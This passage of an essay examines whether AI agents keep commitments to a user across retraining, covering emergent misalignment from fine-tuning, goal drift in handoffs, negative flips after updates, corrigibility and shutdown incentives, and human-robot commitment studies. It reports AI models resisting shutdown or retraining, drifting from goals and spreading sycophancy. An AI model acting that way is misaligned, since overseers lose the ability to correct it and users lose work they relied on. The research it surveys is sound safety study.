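A sceptic could answer that the model never had an intention and simply followed the record. Success after a reminder doesn't rule this out, since an obedient machine with no plans of its own would respond in the same way. Better evidence of an intention would be the model keeping a promise under irrelevant pressure, giving it up for a good reason, and taking the steps needed to fulfil it in the meantime. With the policy in its instructions, gpt-6.1-sol came close to doing the first two. But the policy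 covered what to do in those cases, so the model may again have just been obeying.

The argument that an agent had no intention is strongest when it did nothing that could make its promise come true. If an agent has a scheduler, says "I'll remind you at 9 am" and never sets the reminder, it has not forgotten or changed its mind, because it had no time to do either. People do this too when they say "I'll call you" at the end of a party without intending to. The agents that unknowingly shared a store also had no intention to coordinate, as far as anyone can tell, though each may well have intended to finish its own sum.

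Ana can use these differences when something goes wrong. Suppose the agent merges the Meier and Meyer records after agreeing to ask her first. She can check the log for a message that might have led it to do so. If there is none, she can show the agent the agreement again and give it similar records in a copy of the archive. If it now asks her first, the agreement should be more prominent in its notes. If it still merges the records without asking, better notes will not help, and the software should block any merge she hasn't approved.

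## What retraining changes, and whether an AI partner should accept it

In all those experiments, the models' weights stayed the same. Developers usually retrain a model to improve one thing, such as how the agent handles billing questions. But the same weights determine everything else the agent does, so training on billing questions could change how it treats a note about Ana's old database. Several experiments give evidence of how likely such side effects are, though few test anything like a plan.

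### How far a narrow change spreads

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 invented coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes. Fine-tuning is a comparatively short round of extra training on examples chosen for one purpose. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. But according to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), it also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it might suggest that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment and found it in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

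No developer would knowingly train Ana's agent on sabotaged code. Harmless training is closer to her case and may change the agent less. *Objective Matters* (2026) describes training Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics and then testing it for narcissistic, manipulative and callous traits. After small and medium amounts of training, most changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Longer training had more effect when the model only learned to reproduce example answers than when the method also penalised it for moving away from its earlier behaviour.

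*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on tasks that were not necessarily harmful made models riskier on average in many categories, though Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B-it became safer on copyright. The changes varied so much between models and categories that the paper recommends checking each fine-tuned model category by category. If a developer tells Ana that an update left the agent's average safety score unchanged, an improvement in one area may have offset a decline in the area she depends on.

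### Predicting the spread and limiting it

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that one can predict how misalignment will spread before training starts. They recorded the internal activity that the training prompts produced in the original model, averaged it, and measured how far the activity for each of 822 test prompts was from that average. They then trained the models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The trained models tended to give more harmful answers to the prompts that had been closer to the average. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. For the untrained models it was −0.07. The −0.73 is somewhat inflated because it uses the layer of each network that predicted best,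 but many other layers showed the same pattern.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that training data written as requests for advice spread misalignment much further than the same content written as code. Changing the format alone weakened the effect by 52.5 per cent on average. A model's internal activity before fine-tuning could also predict its scores on particular questions afterwards.

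A developer could use this method to check whether a situation like Ana's lies close to the next batch of training data. Ana could not use it herself, because the method requires access to both the model and the data. The distance may also not predict broken promises as well as it predicts harmful answers.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how strongly a trait learned in one field appears in another. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and tested them on others. Across models and training settings, the two rates followed roughly the same line:

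```
Φ⁻¹(rate in the other field) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained field)
```

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. The slope β is how far the rate for one subject moves on this scale when training moves the rate for another by one unit. Suppose training raises the rate of unsafe medical answers from 50 to 84 per cent, and the rate for DIY questions starts at 20 per cent. When Mukherjee and colleagues changed only the first three layers of the network, the slope for this pair of subjects was 0.63, which would raise the DIY rate to 42 per cent. When they changed only the last three, it was 0.37, which would raise the DIY rate to 32 per cent.

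Developers could therefore limit the spread of unsafe behaviour by training only the later layers. Changing the usual settings, such as the learning rate, reduced the spread mostly by making the model learn less. Training only the later layers did not help with sycophancy, which spread almost completely to the other subjects. This could affect Ana if an agent that had learned to please people on legal questions also became more likely to please the IT colleague who wants the old database switched off. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation explained a median of 94 per cent of the variation for sycophancy, but only 67 per cent for unsafe answers.

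Some remedies hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three: mixing harmless examples into the bad data, fine-tuning the model afterwards on good examples, and "inoculation prompting", in which the training instructions ask for the bad behaviour so that the model doesn't learn to show it unasked. All three could appear to work in ordinary tests, but the bad behaviour returned when the context resembled the original training data. Ana's tests with fake duplicates could miss a change that shows only in such contexts.

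There is also some doubt about how robust the phenomenon is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the effect depended largely on the length of the answers. When the lengths were matched, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. A developer who saw the quick cure might have wrongly concluded that the problem was easy to undo.

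### Keeping what the old version got right

An update can also improve a model overall and still make it fail in some cases that the old version got right. Researchers call these cases negative flips. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give the example of a question about the loudest animal on Earth. The old model chose the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, and its successor chose the howler monkey.

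The rate has two definitions. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which introduced the measure for image recognition, divides the number of flips by the total number of cases, while Sheng and Lu divide it by the number of cases the old version got right. Suppose the old agent copies 900 out of 1,000 difficult records correctly and the new one copies 930, but the new one makes errors in 45 of the original 900. The rate is 4.5 per cent by the first definition and 5 per cent by the second. The developer can truthfully announce an improvement of 30 records, but 45 of Ana's patients now have errors in records that the old agent copied correctly.

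*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) extended the measure to language tasks and found flips even after very slight changes to training. *MUSCLE* (2024) reported rates of more than 60 per cent for some tasks and updates, and more flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. In their main tests, Sheng and Lu examined five updates to small open models. These updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of 500 programming tasks, the old versions solved 121 to 296, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those.

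Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs that an answer had flipped, and found none that worked for every task and update. On one multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence was a useful sign among questions the old model had got right, where a flipped answer looked riskier than an unflipped one 82 to 85 per cent of the time. Across all the questions, this fell to between 59 and 63 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Someone using an updated agent usually doesn't know which answers the old version would have got right, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

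Developers can reduce flips by training the new model partly to imitate the old one, a method called distillation. They can also blend the two models' weights. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), this cut flips by up to a factor of three without losing the new model's accuracy. *MUSCLE* adds a small trained component that makes the new version more compatible with the old one while keeping most of the improvement. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) mentions another approach in its survey of the field, which is to keep the old model's answers available and choose between old and new case by case.

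Every method has a drawback. Imitating the old model limits the new one's improvement where the old one was wrong, and choosing between them case by case means running both. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests to the old model, but this also lost answers that only the new model got right. Only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

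These methods also require knowing the right answer. This is easy for a multiple-choice question, but *FlipGuard* (2024), which tries to prevent flips when developers train models on people's preferences, notes that the quality of open-ended output is hard to determine. Judging a plan is harder still, because whether the agent should turn off the old database on a given day depends on what it agreed with Ana. The developer could test such cases only if Ana supplied them.

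### Working from another model's notes

Replacing a model partway through a job is closer to Ana's situation, because the new model has to continue from what its predecessor left behind. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) reports 58,000 runs, in many of which one model took over a half-finished programming job from another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 79 per cent of the jobs on its own. When it took over from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it solved 69 per cent with the edited files and a full record of the work so far, and 72 per cent with the files alone. The record helped when Haiku took over from Opus. Haiku solved 55 per cent on its own, 61 per cent with Opus's files, and 66 per cent with both the files and the record.

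The record evidently passes on habits as well as facts. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models between the sessions of long shopping, travel and search tasks. On the shopping task, Qwen3.5-27B normally checks its work more often than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, but after inheriting the small model's record, it checked about as rarely as the small model. The small model checked more after inheriting the large model's record. Summarising the record weakened both effects, which helped the large model and hurt the small one.

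If retrained agents respond the same way, Ana could keep a few full examples of well-handled batches in the notes, as well as a summary of what was agreed. The new version might then pick up the old one's habit of checking allergies, even if retraining had made it less inclined to check. She would have to choose the examples carefully, because it might also pick up any bad habits in them.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a successor keeps to a goal. Agents managing a simulated fund were told to maximise profit, but received messages pressing them to reduce emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini gave in over time, while the newer models kept to the instructions for all 30 steps. But when these newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini, several drifted as it had, even though they could still see the original instructions. Some recognised the right goal and still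 failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. A clear statement of the plan in Ana's notes may therefore not be enough if the rest of the record shows an agent departing from it.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether a commitment survives a change to the model's weights. The fine-tuning studies change the weights but then test the model on new questions, and the handoff studies swap in a different model and measure success, habits or obedience to an instruction. To find out what retraining does to a plan, researchers would have to make the plan with the model before retraining it.

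Researchers could have an agent and a scripted user agree on a job with several steps, including a promise due late in the job and a question left open. They would then retrain the model on something unrelated, restart the agent with the same notes and software, and bring it to the point where the promise matters. They would mainly measure whether the agent continues, renegotiates or drops the plan. They would also need to detect an agent that continues but interprets the plan differently, for instance by treating an automatic test as the last check, because Ana would be slow to notice that change.

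The old version also has to continue from the same notes, because agents drop promises even without retraining. The best models in the group-chat experiment dropped them in 8 per cent of runs. At that rate, if runs are independent, an unchanged model will keep a promise in the first of two runs and drop it in the second about 7 per cent of the time. These cases would look like damage from retraining even though the model had not changed. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 8 to 13 per cent, researchers would need roughly 590 runs of each version.

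Even then, they would have learned about only one retraining. A general answer would require many retrainings on different data, which may be the most expensive part of the work. They could use Li and colleagues' measure to decide the order, starting with data close to the promise and moving to data further from it.

Some of the plans should also become bad ideas partway through, so that an agent that never reconsiders doesn't get the highest score.

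### Why a steadier partner may be harder to correct

If retraining turned out to break many plans, one remedy would be an agent that protects its intentions from being retrained. Ana would have a steadier partner. But the developer might be retraining the agent because it merges the wrong patients, and the agent would protect that habit too. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it does not resist correction, retraining or shutdown by those entitled to order it.

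Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigibility" in a 2015 paper. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists their requirements: the agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, neither prevent nor cause the button press, ensure that any agents it builds are also corrigible, and otherwise pursue its goal. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), their broader idea of corrigibility also included not deceiving people and repairing safety measures that break.

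These demands are hard to combine in an agent that simply maximises a score. If finishing an archive scores 10 and being shut down scores 0, the agent gains by disabling the shutdown button. If shutdown scores 15, it gains by getting someone to press the button. Making the two scores equal removes both incentives, but then the agent has no reason to repair the button when it breaks. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single score can meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria across a broad class of situations, including ones where the agent can tamper with its own rewards.

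Retraining gives such an agent a similar incentive. If it wants the archive moved, it can expect a version of itself with other aims to be less likely to move it. *ShutdownMod* (2026) notes that researchers have found some models will interfere with their own shutdown to finish a task.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent will treat human intervention as a loss if it regards its goal as settled and sees nothing to learn from being stopped. One of the main answers is to make the agent unsure of its goal. In the "off-switch game" of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is. For example, Ana's agent might think a mass merge of duplicates has a 70 per cent chance of benefiting her by 10 and a 30 per cent chance of harming her by 20. Going ahead is then worth 1 on average. If the agent lets her stop the merge whenever it would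 do harm, the average rises to 7, so it has a reason to let her keep the off switch. The argument assumes that she can recognise the harmful cases. It also assumes, as *Corrigibility Transformation* objects, that the AI is already trying to serve her interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong changed the learning process instead. They showed that some learning algorithms can be interrupted repeatedly without learning the wrong lesson, such as avoiding the places where people interrupt them. *The Veto Variable* points out that this holds only for particular algorithms and only in the long run.

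Elliott Thornley proposes an agent with incomplete preferences. It would care how well things go over a given length of time but have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one, so it would have no reason to give anything up to keep running. This proposal seems to fit shutdown better than retraining. Retraining may change what an agent pursues without changing how long it runs, and having no preference about length does not obviously make the agent accept that change. *Corrigibility Transformation* directly addresses updates with a method for modifying any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts them.

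Paul Christiano's answer is the closest to how developers shape language models. If training rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown, a model may develop a preference for remaining correctable. But nobody can reliably read that preference, like others, from the model's weights.

These answers are not meant to make the agent commit more firmly to its plan with Ana. An agent that put Gilbert's rule against cancelling unilaterally above everything else would have reason to treat retraining that disrupted the plan as outside interference. Menon and colleagues warn more generally that agents that resist goal drift may also be less corrigible.

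Their results suggest that steadiness and accepting correction do not always conflict. In another test, they changed the agent's instructions after 15 steps to give it the opposite goal. The GPT models, which included the steadiest one in the takeover tests, switched immediately. Qwen3-235B, which had picked up GPT-4o-mini's drift, kept pursuing the old goal. A model may be steady because it keeps track of who has asked it for what, which would also help it notice a proper correction. But changing an instruction is much milder than changing the weights, and the test gave the models no chance to resist retraining.

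### A commitment subject to correction

People often make commitments that someone else can interrupt. An employee who is also an army reservist can promise a colleague that he will finish a project by June, even though the army may call him up in March. If it does, he has not betrayed her, and she would not want him to evade the call-up to finish. The agent could likewise commit to keeping the old database on until Ana's last check, unless someone entitled to correct the agent does so. This exception would be another use of the escape condition q in Levesque and colleagues' logic.

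It has to be clear what counts as a correction. Under the rule that Wei and colleagues use, a company policy could give the developer standing to cancel the promise. But a developer who retrains the agent on billing questions has not released it from its promise, and may never have heard of the old database. The agent should accept that retraining and remain committed to Ana. If the developer had instead found that agents were leaving old databases exposed to hackers, and had trained them to shut these down sooner, that would correct what the agent promised. Ana might then lose that part of the plan, and someone should tell her.

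Models don't reliably tell people that their requests have been cancelled. In one version of the group-chat experiment, Alice let a colleague make decisions about her request, and the colleague cancelled it. Without a written policy, none of the six models told Alice in more than 19 per cent of runs. When a policy required them to tell her, gpt-6.1-sol did so in 88 per cent of runs, but Qwen3.5-9B in only 16 per cent.

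If the exception covers anything the developer does for any reason, the agent is promising little more than to keep the database on unless something makes it stop. A narrower exception, such as one limited to safety faults, would give Ana more to rely on. But somebody has to decide whether a given retraining qualifies, and if the agent decides, it can refuse a correction by calling it illegitimate. Refusing would sometimes be right, because the developer could have bad motives, though the fault that needs correcting might also cause the agent to misjudge whether the retraining is legitimate.

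It seems safer to put the limits on the developer. The agent would accept any retraining that came through the proper channel, and the developer would have to give Ana advance notice, a reason and perhaps compensation. Many workplaces handle disputed orders this way, with the worker complying first and filing a grievance later. Ana would have to file the grievance herself, since the retrained agent may not think there is anything to complain about.

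The agent can still prepare for a shutdown before it yields. For corrigibility, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt also require that the agent keep people informed enough to know when to stop it, and that stopping it do no harm. In the archive, the agent would finish the record it is writing and note which batches Ana has yet to check. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* similarly allows the right response to a shutdown request to depend on the circumstances. It also drops the rule against causing such requests, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown. Ana's agent could thus report a fault in itself even if the repair would end their plan. But the developer should decide how long the agent has to tidy up, because an agent that keeps asking for more time is resisting shutdown.

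The comparison with the reservist fails at the point that matters most to Ana. The reservist can tell his colleague what has changed, as José can when his manager moves him off a project, but the retrained agent may not know what has changed. The retrained agent also has to apply the exception itself, by recognising that nobody has corrected its promise about the database and that it is still bound by it. The missing experiment could measure whether retrained models would do this.

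So the commitment can protect Ana against only some of the ways the plan could fail. Suppose that over six weeks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent forgets the promise or gives in to someone without the authority to change the plan, and an independent 20 per cent chance that retraining removes the agent's disposition to keep the promise. The promise then has a 72 per cent chance of surviving. An agent that took its commitments perfectly seriously could raise this to 80 per cent, but any further increase depends on the developer. The hospital can also move Ana to another job, so what she can offer the agent is conditional too.

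## Experiments with people who work with machines

Ana might not keep to the plan even if the agent does. She might stop checking samples if the first batches turn out well, or she might think of the agent as a tool and drop the project without telling it. Bratman's and Gilbert's conditions apply to both partners, so it matters how people respond to a machine partner. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied this mostly in short tasks with robots and simple computer players.

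### The feeling that "we did it"

Someone who flips a switch and sees the light come on usually feels that she caused it. Psychologists call this feeling a sense of agency. When two people carry a table together, each may also have a sense of joint agency, the feeling that the two of them did it together. If an experimenter asks about this directly, people may give whatever answer seems polite, so many experiments use an indirect measure. The participant presses a button, hears a tone a moment later, and estimates when each happened or how long the gap was. When people press the button voluntarily, they tend to perceive the gap as shorter than it was, an effect called intentional binding. If people show this effect as much for a partner's button presses as for their own, researchers take that as a sign of joint agency.

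By this measure, people can have a sense of joint agency with a robot. *Minimal conditions for the emergence of a vicarious sense of agency* (Roselli, Navare and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which people developed it during a joint task with iCub, a humanoid robot. Other research suggested that it helps if people see the robot as acting intentionally. In a 2026 follow-up, *Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues*, Navare, Hobbelink and colleagues tested whether human-like movement might be enough. Participants did a task with another person and with a robot that a person controlled, so it moved exactly as a human would. The researchers told participants about the controller in one session and said the robot was pre-programmed in another. In every session, participants' time estimates and brain responses were much the same for their partner's actions as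 for their own. The researchers conclude that human-like movement may be enough, however intentional people think the robot's actions are.

This conclusion relies on finding no difference, which could also happen if the measure isn't sensitive to what a partner is like. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) gives some reason to suspect this. In the experiment, 46 students moved a cursor to a virtual button by holding a motorised arm. Sometimes a student controlled the cursor alone, and sometimes its position was the average of the student's position and a partner's. The partner was either another student or a program that picked a button at random and never changed course.

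The students rated their own agency very differently in these conditions. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average was 2.57 when they acted alone, 0.24 with another student and −2.24 with the program. Yet their average time estimates did not differ significantly between the three. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict the effects of a movement. The matter isn't settled, because an earlier study that they discuss found stronger binding with human partners than with a computer, even among people who believed the computer was human. But Roselli and colleagues found binding even when a device pressed the button automatically and nobody moved, so binding alone doesn't seem to show that a person has a partner.

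Ana's agent has no body and acts only through digital commands. According to Roselli and colleagues, earlier studies found that people felt agency over a robot's physical actions but not over its digital commands or the actions of a disembodied computer. If this holds for language-model agents, Ana may feel little agency over what her agent does, even though they work well together. She could still share a plan with it, because Bratman's five conditions don't include a feeling of agency.

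People's beliefs about a machine also affect how they respond to its actions. In a joint Simon task, two partners sit side by side and each responds to a different signal. People are slower when their own signal appears on their partner's side, which suggests that they keep track of the partner's part. *The joint Simon effect depends on perceived agency, but not intentionality* describes an experiment by Stenzel and others in which people did this task with a robot. The effect appeared when people believed that the robot decided for itself using its cameras and a neural network, but not when they believed that an outside computer triggered its responses, even though the robot looked the same in both cases.

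The effect also works in reverse. Navare, Kompatsiari and colleagues found that people were more likely to see iCub as intentional after sharing a task with it. Ana may therefore come to see the agent as a partner just because she has worked with it for weeks, so her impression is weak evidence that it is one.

Seeing a machine as an agent can also reduce a person's own sense of control. Ciardo et al. (2020), in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces ones own sense of agency*, found a similar reduction with a robot and with a human partner, but none with an air pump that affected the task as much as the robot did. If something similar happens in the archive, Ana may feel less responsible for a wrong merge because the agent was involved, even though the hospital holds her responsible.

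### Feeling committed to a machine

Commitment lasts longer than the moment after a button press, so it is closer to what Ana needs. Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, start from a standard definition, in which one person is committed to another in the strict sense if she has assured the other that she will do something, the other has acknowledged this, and both facts are common knowledge. Many people would object that robots can't commit, because a commitment is supposed to hold against tempting alternatives, but a robot always does what its program values most. Even if engineers program it to value keeping its word, it seems to keep its word because of the program rather than the commitment.

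Michael and Salice leave this objection unanswered and study the *sense* of commitment instead, which people can have without a strict commitment. They imagine two factory workers, Polly and Pam, who always smoke together on the balcony during their afternoon break but have never agreed to. If Polly doesn't come one day, she will probably feel that she owes Pam an explanation, and more so after three years of these breaks than after three weeks. She will also feel it more strongly if Pam relies on her for a lighter or climbs five flights of stairs to reach the balcony.

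In their account, I have a sense that you are committed to doing something to the extent that I expect you to do it because I need it for a goal of mine. You have a sense of being committed to the extent that your belief that I expect it motivates you. Either sense can occur without the other, so Ana might feel that the agent is committed to her but not feel committed to it.

People can feel this way even towards things they would never call committed. For example, Sam picks up a ball while tidying, his dog runs over, and Sam feels he now ought to play. Frank relies on his phone for the address of a party, and when the battery dies, he is angry as if the phone had betrayed him. Michael and Salice think engineers could use this tendency to get people to take their medicine or to rely on robots in rescue operations.

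However, retraining changes the agent's weights but not the things that strengthen the feeling. By the fifth week, Ana has repeated the same routine with the agent many times, relied on it for most of the copying and put in a lot of work herself. Her sense that the agent is committed could therefore be strongest just after retraining has removed its disposition to honour the commitment. Michael and Salice recognise that a commitment is only worth relying on if something motivates the other party to honour it. A machine that produced the feeling in people without having that motivation would encourage them to take risks they shouldn't.

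The feeling could still be useful if the agent's behaviour supports it. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) describes how a robot museum guide could do this. The robot would show that it was adapting to the visitor's speed. If she shouted "Wait for me!", it would notice, apologise and slow down. If she stopped following, it would stop too, look back and ask whether everything was all right. The researchers had not built or tested this system, but some of them had noticed in an earlier museum trial that visitors lost interest unless the robot interacted with them throughout.

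They also distinguish predicting what someone will do from holding him to it. If a friend who always orders beer orders wine, you may be surprised, but you won't blame him. If he refuses to give up his seat to an elderly passenger, you may well blame him. An experimenter could find out how people regard an AI agent by having it break an agreement and recording whether they complain or merely adjust. But Frank's anger at his phone shows that blame alone wouldn't prove much. It would be more informative if people blamed the agent less once it gave them a good reason, as they would with a colleague.

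*Joint* commitment may require more from people than this. Salice and Michael (2017) argue in *Joint commitments and group identification in human-robot interaction* that joint commitment involves the notion of a group, so people would have to identify with a group that includes the robot. Ana can expect the agent to copy the next batch, and even feel let down if it doesn't, without thinking of the two of them as "us".

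### How much effort people put in for a partner

People's effort may be a better sign of their commitment than what they say about it. *The Compass of Commitment* presents the hypothesis that a sense of commitment is a disposition to persist in joint action when something more tempting comes along. Experimenters can test for this disposition by making a task increasingly unpleasant and seeing when people quit.

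*Effort and performance in a cooperative activity are boosted by perception*, a 2018 study, used a game of this kind. One player had to solve a mental task to unlock each round. The participant then pressed the space bar faster and faster to collect coins, which both players would share equally. Participants could stop whenever they liked. They worked harder and did better when they perceived that their partner was putting in effort. They didn't know that the partner was a program.

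The experiment therefore doesn't show that people work harder for a partner they know to be a machine, but it suggests that a developer could easily exploit the tendency. If the agent reported that it had spent the night struggling with some badly scanned records, Ana might check the next sample more carefully than if it reported only that the records were done, even though "struggling" may not describe anything that happened.

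*The fruits of our labour* examined a different cue, a partner's willingness to adapt. Participants drummed with one partner whose timing was similar to theirs and another whose timing was different. They could then charge batteries for each partner by pressing the space bar. On average, they pressed it about 246 times for the adaptive partner and about 210 times for the other. The gap was about 53 presses among participants who believed the other partner was able to adapt, but only about 18 among those who believed it was unable to.

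Retraining may make the agent worse at following Ana's corrections. If the drumming result carries over to AI agents, she will put in less effort when she thinks the agent is ignoring her than when she knows the update has made it less able to respond. The developer would then have another reason to announce the update, besides letting Ana prepare. The notice would explain behavior that she might otherwise mistake for stubbornness.

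In the iCub follow-up, Navare and colleagues found signs in movement-related brain activity that people may disengage from a joint action earlier when they know their partner is a robot than when it is human. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be repeated. Disengaging a moment early from a button-pressing task is also very different from abandoning work on an archive in week four.

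### Hikers who have both given up

People may not think about commitment as philosophers say they do, even when their partner is human. Gilbert tells a story about Ned and Olive, who plan to hike to the top of a hill. Ned secretly decides to go only halfway. When a passer-by asks how far they are going, Olive says their intention is to hike to the top, and Gilbert thinks she is right. Bratman thinks they stopped sharing the intention when Ned changed his mind. Michael and Butterfill (2022), in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, say they have no stable intuition about such cases, so they asked people who weren't philosophers.

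In their version, Olive has secretly given up as well. Each participant read this story, one in which both hikers still meant to reach the top, or one in which Olive had set out alone and met Ned on the way. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 whether Olive's statement was accurate and whether the two were committed to reaching the top. A second experiment replaced "Our intention is to hike" with the more natural "We will walk". A third used a five-set tennis match that both players had secretly decided to cut short. The table shows the average ratings.

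| Story and question | Nobody has given up | Both have secretly given up | No joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill, "our intention": statement accurate | 4.56 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| Hill, "our intention": committed | 4.08 | 2.43 | 2.89 |
| Hill, "we will": statement accurate | 4.50 | 2.44 | 2.71 |
| Hill, "we will": committed | 4.19 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| Tennis: statement accurate | 3.88 | 3.47 | – |
| Tennis: committed | 3.70 | 2.83 | – |

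If a shared intention and a joint commitment survive private changes of mind, the first two columns should be about the same. For the hikers, they differ widely, and those who had secretly given up were rated no higher than people who had never made a plan together. The tennis players fit Gilbert's view better on the first question, where the difference was too small to rule out chance, but not on the second. People's ratings of whether the pair had an *obligation* to finish did not depend on whether the pair had given up in any of the stories.

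These results are awkward for Gilbert, who claims that people who share an intention understand that they have obligations to each other. But Michael and Butterfill don't think the results refute her claim. People might link these ideas without being able to say so, or they might find "obligation" too strong a word for a hike. Olive's statement is also insincere in their version, since she has given up too, and some participants may have rated it lower for that reason. The tennis statement, "We are playing a 5-set match", describes what the players are doing as much as what they intend, which might explain its higher ratings.

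Ana's case is closer to Gilbert's original story than to the one the participants read, because after the retraining the agent may have lost its disposition while Ana still intends to finish. Michael and Butterfill did not test a case where only one party gives up. They acknowledge that Gilbert could be right that one party can't cancel alone, even if she is wrong about what happens when both give up.

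Michael and Butterfill also discuss experiments by Javier Gomez-Lavin and Matthew Rachar that are more useful for Ana. These suggested that people feel obliged to tell a partner when they quit, but not to ask permission. Löhr objected that Gomez-Lavin and Rachar had asked whether people *should* notify a partner but whether they *have to* ask permission, and one can think that people should do something without thinking they have to. If the finding holds despite this, most people follow a less strict rule than Gilbert's, and a developer could comply with it. Ana could accept that the agent will be retrained without her permission and still think that somebody should tell her.

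### Reading a partner's moves

The experiments so far have measured feelings, effort and opinions. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, measured how well people and an AI work together. In their opening example, a human and an AI must each fetch either an extinguisher or a hydrant, and they need both to put out a fire. They can't talk, and the human is closer to the hydrant. If the AI assumes that she will take the nearest tool whatever it does, it has to go the long way round to the extinguisher. But if it expects her to watch where it is going, it can head for the hydrant, and she can see from this that she should get the extinguisher.

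To build an AI that does this, they needed a model of how people infer an AI's intention, by which they mean just the goal it is trying to reach. Their model uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

```
belief in goal g after seeing the moves
    ∝ prior belief in g × probability of those moves if g is the goal
```

Suppose an AI is heading for either a star or a triangle, and a person thinks the two are equally likely. She expects it to step left 60 per cent of the time if it is heading for the star and 30 per cent if it is heading for the triangle. Each step to the left doubles the odds in favour of the star, so after three she is 89 per cent confident that the AI is heading there.

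Yu and colleagues recruited nearly 1,000 people online for experiments on an eight-by-eight grid. In the first, 190 people each played 30 games, which the researchers used to learn how people move. Assuming that people always take the shortest path, the researchers predicted only 45 per cent of the moves in the test data. With a neural network trained on the recorded games, they predicted 79 per cent. They could therefore base the AI's model of human inference on the moves people actually make.

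In the second experiment, 300 people watched short sequences of moves and guessed which of two goals each player was heading for. When the AI had not been trained to reveal its goal, they were right only 55 to 60 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Their accuracy rose when the researchers rewarded the AI during training for moves that revealed its goal, and it was highest when that training used the more realistic model of what people expect. This suggests that an AI's intention can be hard to read even in a very simple world with two possible goals, and that developers can make it easier to read.

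In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five AIs. A human and an AI scored if they reached goals of the same type, such as two stars, without colliding. Neither knew in advance which type the other would choose. The AI that accounted for people's beliefs about its goal did significantly better than the others, including one that modelled how people move but assumed they would not react to it.

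The same AI scored 0.77 with a simulated human who read its moves, compared with 0.66 for the AI that only modelled behaviour. With a simulated human who ignored its moves, it scored 0.58, compared with 0.63 for the other AI. An AI that relies on being understood does worse if its partner isn't paying attention. Ana's agent might mark doubtful records, expecting her to notice the marks. If she never looks at them, this would be worse than stopping to ask her.

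This experiment shows that people and an AI coordinate better when each can anticipate the other. It doesn't show that they share an intention, because two strangers on a crowded pavement also anticipate each other without sharing one. Players earned points only by matching, and a game lasted at most 20 moves, so they had no reason to abandon each other and never had to stick to a plan after a better option appeared.

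Experimenters could change the game to test for more than coordination. Halfway through, they could offer the participant a better-paid game to play alone, and record whether she left and whether she signaled to warn the AI first. In other rounds the AI could get stuck, to see whether she would help it even if helping used up a few of her moves. Someone who was only predicting the AI would have no reason to warn it or help it. These results would still be only about the human. To learn whether the AI intended that *they* reach the goal, researchers would have to train it on something other than the points both players receive, then put it through the same tests.

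### Learning a partner that then changes

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes people's behaviour and beliefs remain stable, although people may change how they interpret an AI after long exposure to it. The AI can change too. Suppose an update makes the AI always step left first, whichever goal it has. A person who still interprets its moves as she learned to before the update will be 89 per cent confident after three steps that it wants the star, when she should be only 50 per cent confident.

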